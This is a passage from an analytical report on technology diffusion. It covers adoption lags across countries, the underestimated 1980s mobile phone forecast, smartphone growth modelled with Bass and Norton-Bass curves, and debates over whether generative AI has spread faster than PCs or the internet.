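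The comparison is also somewhat inexact, because "users in virtually every country" describes the first people to try a product, while the historical lags are estimated from the curvature of a long data series. Comin and Hobijn used only series with more than ten yearly observations, so nobody will be able to estimate ChatGPT's lag by their method until the early 2030s. WIPO left generative AI out of its estimates because it lacked long-run data.

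The lags also depend on which date counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a General Motors prototype and solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs, but they date 3G and 4G from their commercial launches. Some of the fall in lags may therefore come from counting from a later stage. ChatGPT's lag is a matter of days if counted from its release, but more than five years if counted from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind it. The two lines give lags of 8.7 and 2.1 years for a 2017 invention, so five years would look ordinary.

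Extending the lines to 2022 also produces the absurd result that poorer countries would get new technology first. Fink and colleagues fit separate lines for advanced and developing economies, and lags fall faster in developing economies because they started out longer. The two lines cross for technologies invented around 1980, and for 2022 they give lags of 10 years for advanced economies and 8 for developing ones. A straight-line trend fails even sooner. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 version found that lags fell by 4.3 years for each later decade of invention, a trend that they noted "cannot go on forever". Starting from the PC's 14 years, that trend gives ChatGPT a lag of minus seven years.

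A forecaster in 2022 would have done better to consider what a country had to buy or build before somebody there could use a chatbot than to extend a trend line. People with an internet connection and a phone or computer needed nothing more, so the forecaster could have expected chatbots to arrive within weeks, but could not have predicted from this how many people would use them or how often.

### What the lags leave out

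A lag measures when a technology arrives in a country, not what share of people use it. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), 27.5 percent of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South. Generative AI had reached nearly all of these countries more than three years earlier. The United States, where ChatGPT was launched, ranked only 21st, with 31.3 percent.

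The data also contain only technologies that spread. For *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri chose 25 of the 104 technologies in their dataset because these had good records in both rich and poor countries. They assumed that the 25 represent all technologies invented in the period. Fink and colleagues started from the same 25 and added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network. A technology that people abandoned after a few years leaves no long data series, so it has no measured lag. The trend therefore describes successful technologies, as do most published values of p and q.

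Fink and colleagues dropped any estimate that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention or that was not statistically different from zero. Of 2,233 country-technology pairs, 1,275 (57 percent) passed. Almost every estimate for PCs passed (63 of 64), but only 20 of 117 did for fertilizer. Comin and Hobijn, who kept 65 percent of their estimates, explain that estimates usually fail because the data are too noisy to show any curvature or begin long after the technology arrived, when the curve is already flat. In some African countries, use accelerated over time after civil war or decolonization, contrary to the model.

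The missing estimates can bias the results. Comin and Hobijn suspect that usable data are scarcest for old technologies in poor countries, where lags were longest, which would make poor countries look quicker to adopt than they were. For recent technologies, the significance test can reject a lag estimate for being close to zero even if the curve fits well.

The post-1990 line is even weaker because it is based only on 2G, 3G and 4G. Only 98 of the 251 estimates for these networks passed, and the line for advanced economies uses 12 observations. The networks belong to one industry, and each could reuse masts, companies and customers from the one before. The data also count people living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

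Some of the estimated lags may also reflect when agencies began collecting data rather than when countries adopted the technology. The series for 2G, 3G and 4G begin nine, six and three years after launch, and the average lags are eight, seven and two years. The data for electric cars begin in 2010, 37 years after the prototype, and the estimated lag is also 37 years, with hardly any variation between countries. Carmakers did start selling electric cars in volume around 2010, so that estimate may still be right.

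### Intensity of use

Economists also measure intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived. Comin and Mestieri observed that a technology's curves have much the same shape in different countries but are shifted sideways or up and down. Sideways shifts represent differences in adoption lag, and vertical shifts represent differences in intensity.

Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in an earlier version of that paper, give two examples. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships is 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for computers is only 11 years behind America's. But the vertical gap, which reflects the difference in use, is wider for computers. Relative to the size of the economy, Britain had about 2.5 times as much shipping as Indonesia, and the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

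Across the 25 technologies, adoption lags fell faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones, but the gap in intensity of use was wider for newer technologies. After allowing for income, non-Western countries used a technology at 47 percent of the Western level on average. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in lags and intensity together account for 75 percent of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

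After adding more recent technologies, Fink and colleagues found that average intensity in developing economies was 53 percent of the advanced-economy level. For mobile networks, it was 110 percent for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. The researchers see this as leapfrogging, in which countries with few fixed telephone lines went straight to mobile.

The 135 percent figure for 4G is probably due partly to how intensity is measured. Intensity is relative to income, so the figure does not mean that more people in poor countries have 4G. Coverage also cannot exceed the whole population, which limits how far a rich country can pull ahead. Developing economies reach only 43 percent of the advanced level for mobile phones, which the data list separately, and 44 percent for the internet, although the internet arrived in six years on average. There is also a wide gap in plain coverage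 of 5G, the newest network. WIPO reports that 12 percent of Africans had access to it in 2023, compared with 74 percent of Europeans.

WIPO's opening chapter, *How do new technologies diffuse?*, suggests that generative AI may follow 3G and 4G towards convergence between countries, since it runs on the same kind of infrastructure and several middle-income countries use it more than their incomes would predict. But Microsoft's figures show that the gap between North and South was still widening in early 2026. Both can be true if large middle-income countries are catching up while the poorest are not. Liu and Wang found that middle-income economies produced more than half of ChatGPT's traffic in March 2024, and low-income economies less than 1 percent.

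Intensity of use also limits what an S-curve can forecast. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, cited by Fink and colleagues, found that a country's level of use typically does not follow a logistic curve. Total use can keep growing after adoption reaches its ceiling, for example when households that already have electricity plug in more appliances. In Comin and Hobijn's equation, use grows quickly at first and then settles into a steady trend without ever leveling off.

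If the invented assistant app stops growing at 30 million adopters but each of them sends 15 percent more requests every year, total requests double about every five years. An electricity company or a chip maker would need to forecast requests.

### Why newer technologies arrive sooner

WIPO attributes faster spread mainly to existing infrastructure. The telephone needed wires and exchanges, and the car needed roads and filling stations. A chatbot needs a device and a connection, which billions of people already had in 2022. The devices, connections and accounts people already have are the installed base on which a new product can run. WIPO adds that many generative AI tools are cheap or free because providers are competing for an early position.

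Electric cars and solar power fit this explanation. Both are recent technologies, but they have lags like those of older ones because they depend on charging points, grid connections or storage that take years and a lot of money to build. Infrastructure doesn't fully explain the lags, though. Mobile phones needed new networks of masts while PCs needed little more than a socket, yet both had an average lag of 14 years. Price probably held back the PC, which was expensive for most of that time.

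The report lists other causes. News of an invention travelled by post in the early 19th century and now reaches most places at once. Countries also differ in their regulation and in their skills for using and adapting a technology. Genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, and growers have to adapt them to local soil, climate and pests. Genetically modified cotton reached 80 percent of cotton land in about ten years in the United States and five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process.

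Technologies have also spread faster within countries. WIPO summarises a study by Christophe Van den Bulte (2000) of 31 electrical household goods that reached American homes between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved. Van den Bulte attributed the change to rising incomes, low unemployment, changes in the population, and the nature of the products, including whether the infrastructure they needed already existed. Most of these conditions can reverse. A forecaster who expects each new product to spread faster than the last is assuming that incomes will keep rising and that the next product will need no new infrastructure.

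Existing infrastructure also limits how many people a product can reach. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* names electricity, connectivity and computing as the foundations of AI use and estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics. Until that changes, they cannot use any chatbot, however quickly it reached their country. Language limits use further. Even after allowing for income and internet access, Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where AI systems have little text in the main languages to learn from.

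The argument does not apply equally to all consumer AI products. A chatbot or software agent can reach anyone with a suitable phone on the day of its release, but an AI device has to be manufactured, shipped and sold to each user. How quickly ChatGPT arrived is therefore a poor guide to how soon an AI wristband or home robot will reach the same countries.

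## Mobile phones and smartphones: forecasts that were too low

The most quoted failed technology forecast was too low. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, the consultancy McKinsey told the telephone company AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The country had 109 million, about 120 times as many.

### Who made the forecast

AT&T almost certainly had a forecast of about that size, but the evidence that McKinsey produced it is thin. The best source, the economist Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), reports that AT&T predicted about one million subscribers in 1999. Hausman dates the prediction to the break-up of AT&T in the early 1980s, when nobody yet knew whether the parent company or its local telephone companies would inherit the mobile licences. Sheth and Sisodia, two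 business professors writing in the mid-1990s, give the figure as 900,000 by 2000 and credit Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. A company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, also attributes a forecast of 900,000 to AT&T, in projections it filed with the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator.

The attribution to McKinsey comes from later retellings, which disagree about what the number counted. WatersTechnology applies it to the United States, while *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, in the newsletter So What?, applies it to the whole world. McKinsey may have done the work behind AT&T's filing, but these retellings don't establish that.

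The break-up of AT&T explains much of its early exit from mobile phones, which the newsletter attributes to the forecast. Hausman reports that the FCC gave one of the two licences in each city to the local telephone company, usually one that AT&T had just lost in the break-up. AT&T later paid $3.8 billion for a third of McCaw Cellular, a mobile company, and in 1994 completed an $11.5 billion merger with it.

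The same forecast led Craig McCaw, a cable television entrepreneur, to start McCaw Cellular. After seeing AT&T's projections in 1981, he began buying licences at about $4.50 per resident of the area covered, and he used AT&T's data to persuade bankers to lend. Even 900,000 subscribers looked like a good business at early prices. Sheth and Sisodia put the typical subscriber's spending in 1985 at $197 a month, which comes to $2.1 billion a year for 900,000 people.

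### A ceiling set by the first handsets

Commercial service began in October 1983, and American subscribers passed one million less than four years later, according to the trade paper RCR Wireless. Subscribers had therefore passed the forecast for 2000 by 1987. The later figures come from *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry* (Anderson's 1995 testimony to Congress as an official of its audit office), Hausman, and *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* (a White House report).

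| Date | US subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 340,000 | Anderson |
| 1990 | 5.3 million | Anderson |
| February 1995 | over 25 million | Anderson |
| End of 1996 | 42 million | Hausman |
| End of 1999 | 86 million | White House |

The forecast makes more sense as an estimate of how many people wanted the product as it was around 1980. Bell Labs engineers had developed the cellular idea for police patrol cars, and the mobile service on sale before 1983 was a car telephone. A handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the early 1980s. In the newsletter's version, McKinsey cited bulky handsets, poor battery life and patchy coverage. A few hundred thousand business people with long drives and large expense accounts would have been a reasonable upper limit on the number of buyers for that product.

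All of those limits then eased. Sheth and Sisodia report that by the mid-1990s, basic handsets cost less than $100 and carriers gave many away to new subscribers. The weight of a typical phone fell by more than half between 1992 and 1994. Average monthly spending dropped from $197 to about $70 as lighter users joined. Business users bought 71 percent of the phones sold in 1988, but by 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered them.

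Falling prices explain only part of the growth. Hausman estimated demand in the thirty largest American metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993, counting both the monthly bill and the cost of the handset. A 10 percent lower price went with about 5 percent more subscribers. With price, income and population held constant, there were about 3.4 times as many subscribers in 1993 as in 1989. Price alone would have had to fall by about 90 percent to produce the same increase. Hausman's yearly figures can't separate the effect of people learning from one another from that of better phones and coverage, but a forecaster who had predicted only the price correctly would still have been far too low. Areas where the journey to work was 10 percent longer also had about 10 percent more subscribers, so the phone's link to the car was still visible ten years after launch.

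The Bass equation shows why an error in the ceiling makes a forecast so inaccurate. The table gives predicted subscribers 17 years after launch, roughly the end of 2000, for a ceiling of 900,000, as in the forecast, and for one of 200 million, roughly the number of American adults at the time. The first row uses the textbook averages, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, and the other rows use lower values for both.

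| Speed of adoption | Ceiling 0.9 million | Ceiling 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook p and q | 0.89 million | 197 million |
| Both halved | 0.63 million | 140 million |
| Both cut to a quarter | 0.23 million | 51 million |

The actual figure was 109 million. With the high ceiling, a forecaster who got the speed wrong by a factor of four would still have predicted about half that number. With the low ceiling, the prediction can never exceed 900,000, whatever the values of p and q. Most curves are close to their ceilings after 17 years, so the accuracy of a long-range forecast depends mostly on its estimate of the ceiling.

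Later forecasts were also low. Hausman notes that demand in the late 1980s was well above every forecast he had seen from mobile companies or equipment makers, and that networks in Los Angeles and New York ran short of capacity. Sheth and Sisodia reported an industry forecast of well over 100 million subscribers worldwide by 1998, which they thought was conservative. The White House report projected more than 600 million by the end of 2000. Yet Sheth and Sisodia described such a wild underestimate of a new technology as rare, which is a reason not to treat the mobile phone as typical.

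### The smartphone curve

Smartphones are better documented, because Pew Research Center has asked Americans about them since 2011. The figures below are from its *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), with one survey chosen for each year.

| Survey | Adults with any mobile phone | Adults with a smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 83% | 35% |
| April 2012 | 88% | 46% |
| January 2013 | 89% | 51% |
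| January 2014 | 90% | 58% |
| April 2015 | 92% | 67% |
| April 2016 | 92% | 72% |
| January 2018 | 95% | 77% |
| February 2019 | 96% | 81% |
| February 2021 | 97% | 85% |
| September 2023 | 97% | 90% |
| June 2024 | 98% | 91% |
| June 2026 | 98% | 91% |

Individual survey estimates are noisy. Pew put smartphone ownership at 59 percent in December 2014 and 67 percent four months later, too large an increase to be entirely real. Pew also switched from telephone interviews to web and postal surveys in 2023, which may account for some of the rise from 85 to 90 percent.

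Smartphone ownership took six years to rise from about 50 percent of adults to about 80 percent, from January 2013 to February 2019. The time from 10 to 50 percent is harder to establish, because more than a third of adults already had a smartphone when Pew first asked. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 91 percent, fitted through the readings for May 2011 and January 2013, passes 10 percent in September 2007, which would make the rise to 50 percent a little over five years. The true time may be shorter, because the iPhone went on sale only in June 2007, and it and its imitators probably made the curve steeper.

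The statistics site Expanded Ramblings cites 5.78 billion mobile phone users in October 2025, about 70 percent of the world's population, and 1.24 billion smartphones shipped worldwide in 2024. The user count includes people with basic phones, so the 70 percent is not a smartphone penetration rate.

A 2007 forecast for the iPhone repeated the error of 1980 on a smaller scale. That April, two months before the phone went on sale, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, told *USA Today* that it had no chance of a significant market share. He cited its $500 price, even with a carrier subsidy, and suggested that Apple might get 2 or 3 percent of the 1.3 billion phones sold each year. At first even this looked too high. *Dumb iPhone predictions* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) reported that by October 2008 Apple had shipped 10 million iPhones that year, less than 1 percent of 1.3 billion. But Apple was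 already outselling BlackBerry, the leading business smartphone, and a newer iPhone cost $199 with a contract. In January 2026 Apple's operating system had 29 percent of the world mobile market, according to figures that Expanded Ramblings takes from the web traffic tracker StatCounter. That figure measures use, so it is not directly comparable with Ballmer's share of sales, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

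*Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets* (2021) applied a standard Bass curve, which assumes a fixed ceiling on total sales, to cumulative world smartphone sales. The curve fitted the data reasonably well but disagreed seriously with forecasts of future sales. Three versions with a ceiling that changes over time all fitted significantly better. Part of that improvement probably reflects replacement sales, which keep adding to the total long after new buyers run out.

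### Why smartphones spread quickly

Mobile phones spread slowly at first. Hausman puts penetration at about 16 percent of Americans at the end of 1996, thirteen years after launch. Smartphones skipped most of that slow stage because by 2011 more than four in five adults already owned a mobile phone and would soon need to replace it, so they were choosing which phone to buy next.

When people already own a basic phone, how fast smartphones spread depends on how often they replace it. The share of American adults with a mobile phone that was not a smartphone fell from 48 percent in May 2011 to 38 percent in January 2013, while smartphone ownership grew by about 10 percentage points a year. If owners of basic phones replaced them every three years, about 14 percent of adults did so each year, and roughly two-thirds of them must have chosen a smartphone to produce that growth. With a two-year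 cycle, fewer than half would have been enough, so smartphone ownership could grow this fast without everyone wanting one urgently.

Carriers made the choice easier by hiding the price. Sheth and Sisodia describe how the industry sold handsets below cost and recovered the money through service contracts, except in California, where the practice was not allowed. Carriers later sold smartphones the same way. The practice also brought in many customers who spent little, and carriers lost money on some of them.

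Social influence probably helped as well. *Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017) used records from the mobile operator Telenor to map which iPhone owners were in contact with one another. As the phone spread, almost all the growth in connected groups of owners was in the largest group, which the researchers took as a sign that the iPhone was spreading through social ties. But friends tend to have similar incomes and tastes, so this pattern could overstate how much people copied one another. The records also show the iPhone 3G displacing the original model. The two had equal numbers of users on the network in early 2009, and the original eventually fell to a tenth of all iPhones there.

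### The Norton and Bass model of generations

A plain Bass curve treats the smartphone as a new product starting from zero. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, combined diffusion with substitution, so that a new generation takes over the old one's users and also attracts people the old one would never have reached. Let m₁ be the ceiling of the first generation and m₂ the additional people whom only the second can attract. F₁ and F₂ are Bass curves, each counted from its own launch, so F₂ is zero until the second generation arrives. The number of users of each generation is then

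first generation: S₁ = m₁F₁(1 − F₂)

second generation: S₂ = F₂(m₂ + m₁F₁)

The factor 1 − F₂ removes everyone who has switched to the second generation from the first, and the second equation adds them to the second. The total is S₁ + S₂ = m₁F₁ + m₂F₂, so switching alone does not change it.

Suppose basic phones can reach 80 percent of adults, and smartphones, launched 15 years later, can bring in another 15 percent. Suppose also that both generations have the textbook values of p and q.

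| Years after smartphone launch | Basic phones | Smartphones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 0% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 72.3% | 8.0% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 53.3% | 31.4% | 84.7% |
| 8 | 27.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| 12 | 7.3% | 86.3% | 93.6% |

After five years, 31.4 percent of adults have a smartphone, and the additional group accounts for only 5 points of that. A forecaster who looked only at smartphone sales would see a boom, while the share of people with any phone had risen by 7 points.

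A forecaster who assumes the same p and q for every generation can estimate them from the old product before the new one has any sales. The old product's sales can't be used to estimate m₂ in the same way, because the people counted in m₂ never bought the old product. Norton and Bass tested the model by fitting it to part of their data and projecting later shipments.

The original model also does not distinguish people who trade in an old phone from people who would have bought a basic phone but go straight to a smartphone. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* (Jiang and Jain, 2012) separates the two groups without adding any parameters, and reports better fits and forecasts. The number of transferred users is m₁F₁F₂. Its growth rate is the sum of m₁F₁ × dF₂/dt, from existing owners who switch, and m₁F₂ × dF₁/dt, from newcomers who leapfrog. The second part was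 small in the United States in 2011, where basic phones were near their ceiling. It matters more where a new generation arrives while the old one is still spreading.

Substitution can also slow down near the end. Langrené and colleagues trace substitution models to Mansfield (1961) and Fisher and Pry (1971). In the Fisher-Pry model, the ratio of new-product users to old-product users grows by a constant percentage each year. Among American mobile phone owners, the ratio of smartphones to basic phones rose from 0.73 in May 2011 to 1.34 in January 2013, or about 45 percent a year. Extending that rate would have put smartphones at 93 percent of mobile phones by February 2019, but by Pew's figures the share was 84 percent. A forecaster who avoided the famous underestimate could therefore still have overestimated how fast the last users would switch. Some people kept their basic phones, and in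 2026, 14 percent of Americans aged 65 and over still had one.

### What carries over to AI products

The fixed ceiling on adoption is the part of this history that applies most directly to AI. A survey that asks people whether they would use today's chatbot estimates a ceiling only for that chatbot, and these products change faster than phones did. A forecaster can limit the error by estimating a ceiling for each of several levels of price, reliability and range of tasks, then separately judging how likely each level is by a given date. In 1980 this would have meant asking who would want a $100 phone that fit in a pocket. The method works only if the improvements happen, and a forecaster could have written an equally hopeful list of improvements for products that never improved enough.

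Falling prices helped mobile phones spread. The handset went from about $4,000 to free over roughly a decade, and each cut opened the market to more people. Chatbots cannot get the same boost because many were free from the start, and their price could even rise. Providers pay for the computing power behind every question a free user asks, much as carriers paid up front to subsidise handsets, and they could restrict the free version to reduce that expense.

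The generations model does not fit AI products well. When a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, every user can switch the same day without buying anything, so F₂ jumps from zero to one and there is no replacement cycle to forecast. This is partly true when a company offers agents to its existing chatbot users, but they still have to start using them. The number of new people the better product attracts, m₂, remains uncertain, as does how much more existing users do with it. For phones, m₂ was already the hardest number to estimate, and the Norton and Bass model does not separately track the increase in use by existing users.

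Mobile phone owners also had reasons to keep their phones that chatbot users lack. They had paid for a device or signed a contract, and friends and employers used their number. Carriers still lost about 3 percent of their customers every month in the mid-1990s, or roughly 30 percent a year, according to Sheth and Sisodia, but many of those customers presumably moved to the rival carrier and kept using a mobile phone. A chatbot user can stop altogether at no cost, so early sign-ups are weaker evidence of lasting use than early phone subscriptions were.

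The spread of AI features that need new hardware still depends on how often people replace their phones. With 1.24 billion smartphones shipped a year and 5.78 billion mobile users, a feature built into every new phone would take nearly five years to reach all of them, even if each person bought exactly one. A separate AI device would spread even more slowly unless it replaced something people were about to buy anyway.

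## Personal computers and the internet as yardsticks for generative AI

Commentators usually compare generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, to the personal computer or the internet. Most of these comparisons go back to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), a working paper that *Management Science* published in revised form in 2026. Its best-known finding is that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's launch, about twice the share that used the internet or a PC at a similar stage.

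### The survey

In October 1984, the US Census Bureau added questions about computers to its monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, including whether people directly used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. Forty years later, Bick and colleagues asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and asked a similar question about use outside work.

The generative AI figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. It copies the questions about work in the government's Current Population Survey, runs in the same weeks, and weights its answers to match the government's figures on age, education, employment and occupation. The main results combine the August and November 2024 surveys, with more than 10,000 respondents. The Census Bureau's comparable question about the internet dates only from 2001, so the earlier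 internet figures come from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. It estimates use from the records of regulators and service providers, and its figures cover all ages.

Bick and colleagues start each technology's clock at what they consider its first mass-market product.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Reading | Years since start | Share using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August and November 2024 | 2 | 39.6% |
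| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | 1997 | 2 | about 20% |
| PC | IBM PC, August 1981 | October 1984 | 3 | about 20% |

Generative AI's lead over personal computers came mainly from use outside work. At work, 27 percent of employed people used generative AI after two years, compared with 25 percent who used a computer after three. Outside work, the figures were 34 percent and 5 percent. The internet data do not separate use at work from use outside it.

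People who join online survey panels may be more interested in technology, which would make AI use look too high in a comparison with government interviews from 1984. Bick and colleagues checked their figures against a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address and included those without internet access. Pew found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and Bick and colleagues found that 29 percent used it. Their survey took place six to nine months later, while ChatGPT was growing, so the online panel does not seem to have exaggerated use by much.

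The larger problem was the order of the questions. The 2024 survey first asked whether people had heard of generative AI and skipped the rest for the quarter who said no. In August 2025 Bick and colleagues gave this version to a random part of their sample and asked the others directly whether they used generative AI. Awareness was 80 percent in the first group and 88 percent in the second, possibly because some people guessed that saying no would shorten the survey. Correcting for this raised the 2024 estimates of use by five or six percentage points, to 45 percent overall.

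The correction also affected the finding about work. Adjusted use at work was 33 percent in August 2024 and 31 percent in November. An October 2025 revision by Bick and colleagues still described adoption at work as equally fast for generative AI and the PC, but the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* describes it as faster for generative AI. The adjusted figures are probably the better match for 1984, when interviewers did not first ask people whether they had heard of computers. The adjustment assumes that the bias measured in 2025 was the same size a year earlier. The share of people claiming awareness under the old question order had hardly changed, which supports that assumption.

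### Moving the clock

Bick and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the three start dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They also note that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Earlier start dates make both the PC and the internet look slower to spread. PC use reached 20 percent seven years after 1977, and internet use reached 20 percent six years after the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991.

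Only an earlier start date for AI can remove its lead. The table uses the economists' start dates for PCs and the internet but moves AI's back, first to 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, and then to 2017, the date of the transformer paper. The PC figures for years four and seven and the internet figure for year four are linear interpolations between published readings. The internet figure for year seven is a published reading.

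| Start of AI's clock | AI's age in 2024 | AI | Internet at that age | PC at that age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 years | 40–45% | 20% | under 20% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 4 years | 40–45% | about 36% | about 23% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 7 years | 40–45% | 60% | about 31% |

If AI's start is dated to 2020, its adoption is only slightly ahead of the internet's, and if it is dated to 2017, AI is well behind. But in the 2017 row, AI's start is a research paper, while the internet's is its commercial opening. If the internet's start is dated to 1991 instead, its adoption was only about 28 percent after seven years, and AI is ahead again.

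Measured from the earliest chatbots, AI has spread more slowly than the internet. ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, dates from 1966, so AI took 58 years to reach its 2024 level. The internet's ancestor, the research network ARPANET, began in 1969, and 60 percent of Americans were online 33 years later. This comparison is a poor guide to demand, because ELIZA could do almost none of the things people now ask of a chatbot. *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025), a review of adoption data by the research group Epoch AI, similarly objects to any start before about 2020 because earlier language models were much less useful.

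A forecaster usually wants to know how quickly people take up a product once they can get it, so the mass-market rule is sensible. It excludes GPT-3, which OpenAI first offered to developers through a waiting list. It might include Midjourney, an image generator that opened to the public in July 2022 and that the survey names as an example of generative AI. Including Midjourney would move the start only four months earlier, and AI keeps its overall lead either way.

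The comparison at work is much more fragile. If AI's start is dated to 2020, it took four years to reach roughly the level that computers reached in three. The 1984 question also asked about a "computer", not a PC, so it counted clerks who used mainframe terminals. Offices had such terminals well before 1981, so counting from that year misses the early growth in computer use at work.

### What each technology required

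A household that wanted a PC in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine. Getting online in 1997 required a modem, a subscription and usually a computer. ChatGPT required a free account and internet access, which about 97 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had at home by 2022. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, Evans calls this comparison skewed because ChatGPT is a website that had constant media coverage and needed no thousand-dollar device.

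The split between work and home supports this explanation. Employers generally paid for office computers, so workers in 1984 could use them for free, and AI's lead at work is small or absent. At home, where users had to pay for the computer, AI's lead is nearly sevenfold. Bick and colleagues say lower cost is a likely reason for the difference, and add that similar adoption rates at work do not imply similar benefits.

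In the probit model, a price near zero brings in people who gain very little from the product. Most of the 5 percent of adults who used a computer at home in 1984 belonged to households that had judged it worth a large purchase, while an adult who asked a chatbot for one birthday poem counted as a user in 2024. The 39.6 percent is therefore much better evidence of how easy generative AI was to try than of how much people valued it.

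### The sceptical reading

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case against unusually fast adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have effects on the scale of electricity's, but over a long period. In his slides on the argument, Narayanan divides the process into invention, products, early adoption and adaptation. Adaptation is the stage when people and organisations change how they work. User counts measure early adoption, but most economic effects depend on adaptation.

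Their main figures, from the first version of the economists' paper, are that 40 percent of adults used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan converts this into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or 25 percent on each assisted hour. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes a passage from the essay concluding that, depending on the measure, AI adoption may have been "much slower than PC adoption".

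The range for work hours is wide because people reported their use in broad categories. For example, someone might have worked 40 hours over five days, used AI on several but not all of those days, and chosen "between 15 minutes and one hour" a day. Their AI use could have been as low as 15 minutes on two days, or 1.3 percent of their work hours, or as high as an hour on four days, or 10 percent. Later versions of the paper put the total for all workers at 1 to 5 percent of work hours, and then at 1 to 7 percent.

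The 1984 survey did not ask about hours, so nobody can check directly whether PC use was deeper. A quarter of workers used a computer that year. If they worked average hours, they would have had to use it for about 20 minutes of an eight-hour day to match the bottom of AI's range, and about two and a quarter hours to match the top. Secretaries and other administrative staff were among the heaviest adopters, and many of them probably typed for longer than that. The essay's suggestion is therefore plausible for work, but it is harder to defend for home use, where the few computer users of 1984 would have needed about seven times as many hours each as AI users to make up for their smaller numbers.

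Narayanan and Kapoor added more evidence in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The guide distinguishes deployment, which makes a capability available to users, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, were released, less than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024, even though most doctors used AI for something, such as transcribing dictated notes.

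The guide also criticizes a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Social networks like Instagram are of little use until friends join, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged for a subscription. Two months is also too short for people to have changed how they work. According to the guide, ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later, after curious people had tried it.

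### Replies and later data

Epoch AI concludes that people have adopted AI faster than almost any earlier technology. It fitted trends to the dates when American households adopted electricity, telephones, microwaves and other goods, then extended the trends to 2022. On those trends, ChatGPT would have taken about 8 years to reach 10 percent of the population and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT reached 10 percent in just under two years and 30 percent about six months later, counting only weekly users.

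The household data, like most published values of p and q, describe successes, in this case goods that eventually reached 70 percent of homes, which makes ChatGPT's lead more impressive. More important for forecasting, the time goods took to reach 70 percent fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000, but the time to reach 10 percent hardly changed. Adoption of past technologies therefore sped up mainly in the later stages, while ChatGPT's advantage so far is at the start. Its early speed does not by itself imply that the later stages will be short.

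ChatGPT's growth slowed after the first burst of users but then picked up again, which favours the optimists. According to Epoch AI, it had about 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025. The share who paid for it fell over the same period from about 5.5 to 4 percent, as a sceptic would expect if newer users got less out of it.

In 2025, evidence was mixed on whether people were using AI more heavily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the volume of text its systems processed had grown 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024, while the number of users roughly tripled. Epoch AI infers that volume per user may have risen up to 20-fold. Some of that increase could come from companies building OpenAI's models into their own software, or from longer answers, neither of which requires people to change their habits. Pew found little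 change in how often people said they interacted with chatbots between 2022 and 2024, but Gallup found the share of workers using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11 to 19 percent between 2023 and June 2025.

The figure for "thinking" models is also weaker evidence of slow human learning than it once seemed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically between quick and lengthy reasoning. Usage had been low partly because few people opened the menu for choosing a model. A redesign can remove that kind of barrier in a day, but it cannot change how a hospital or an office is organised.

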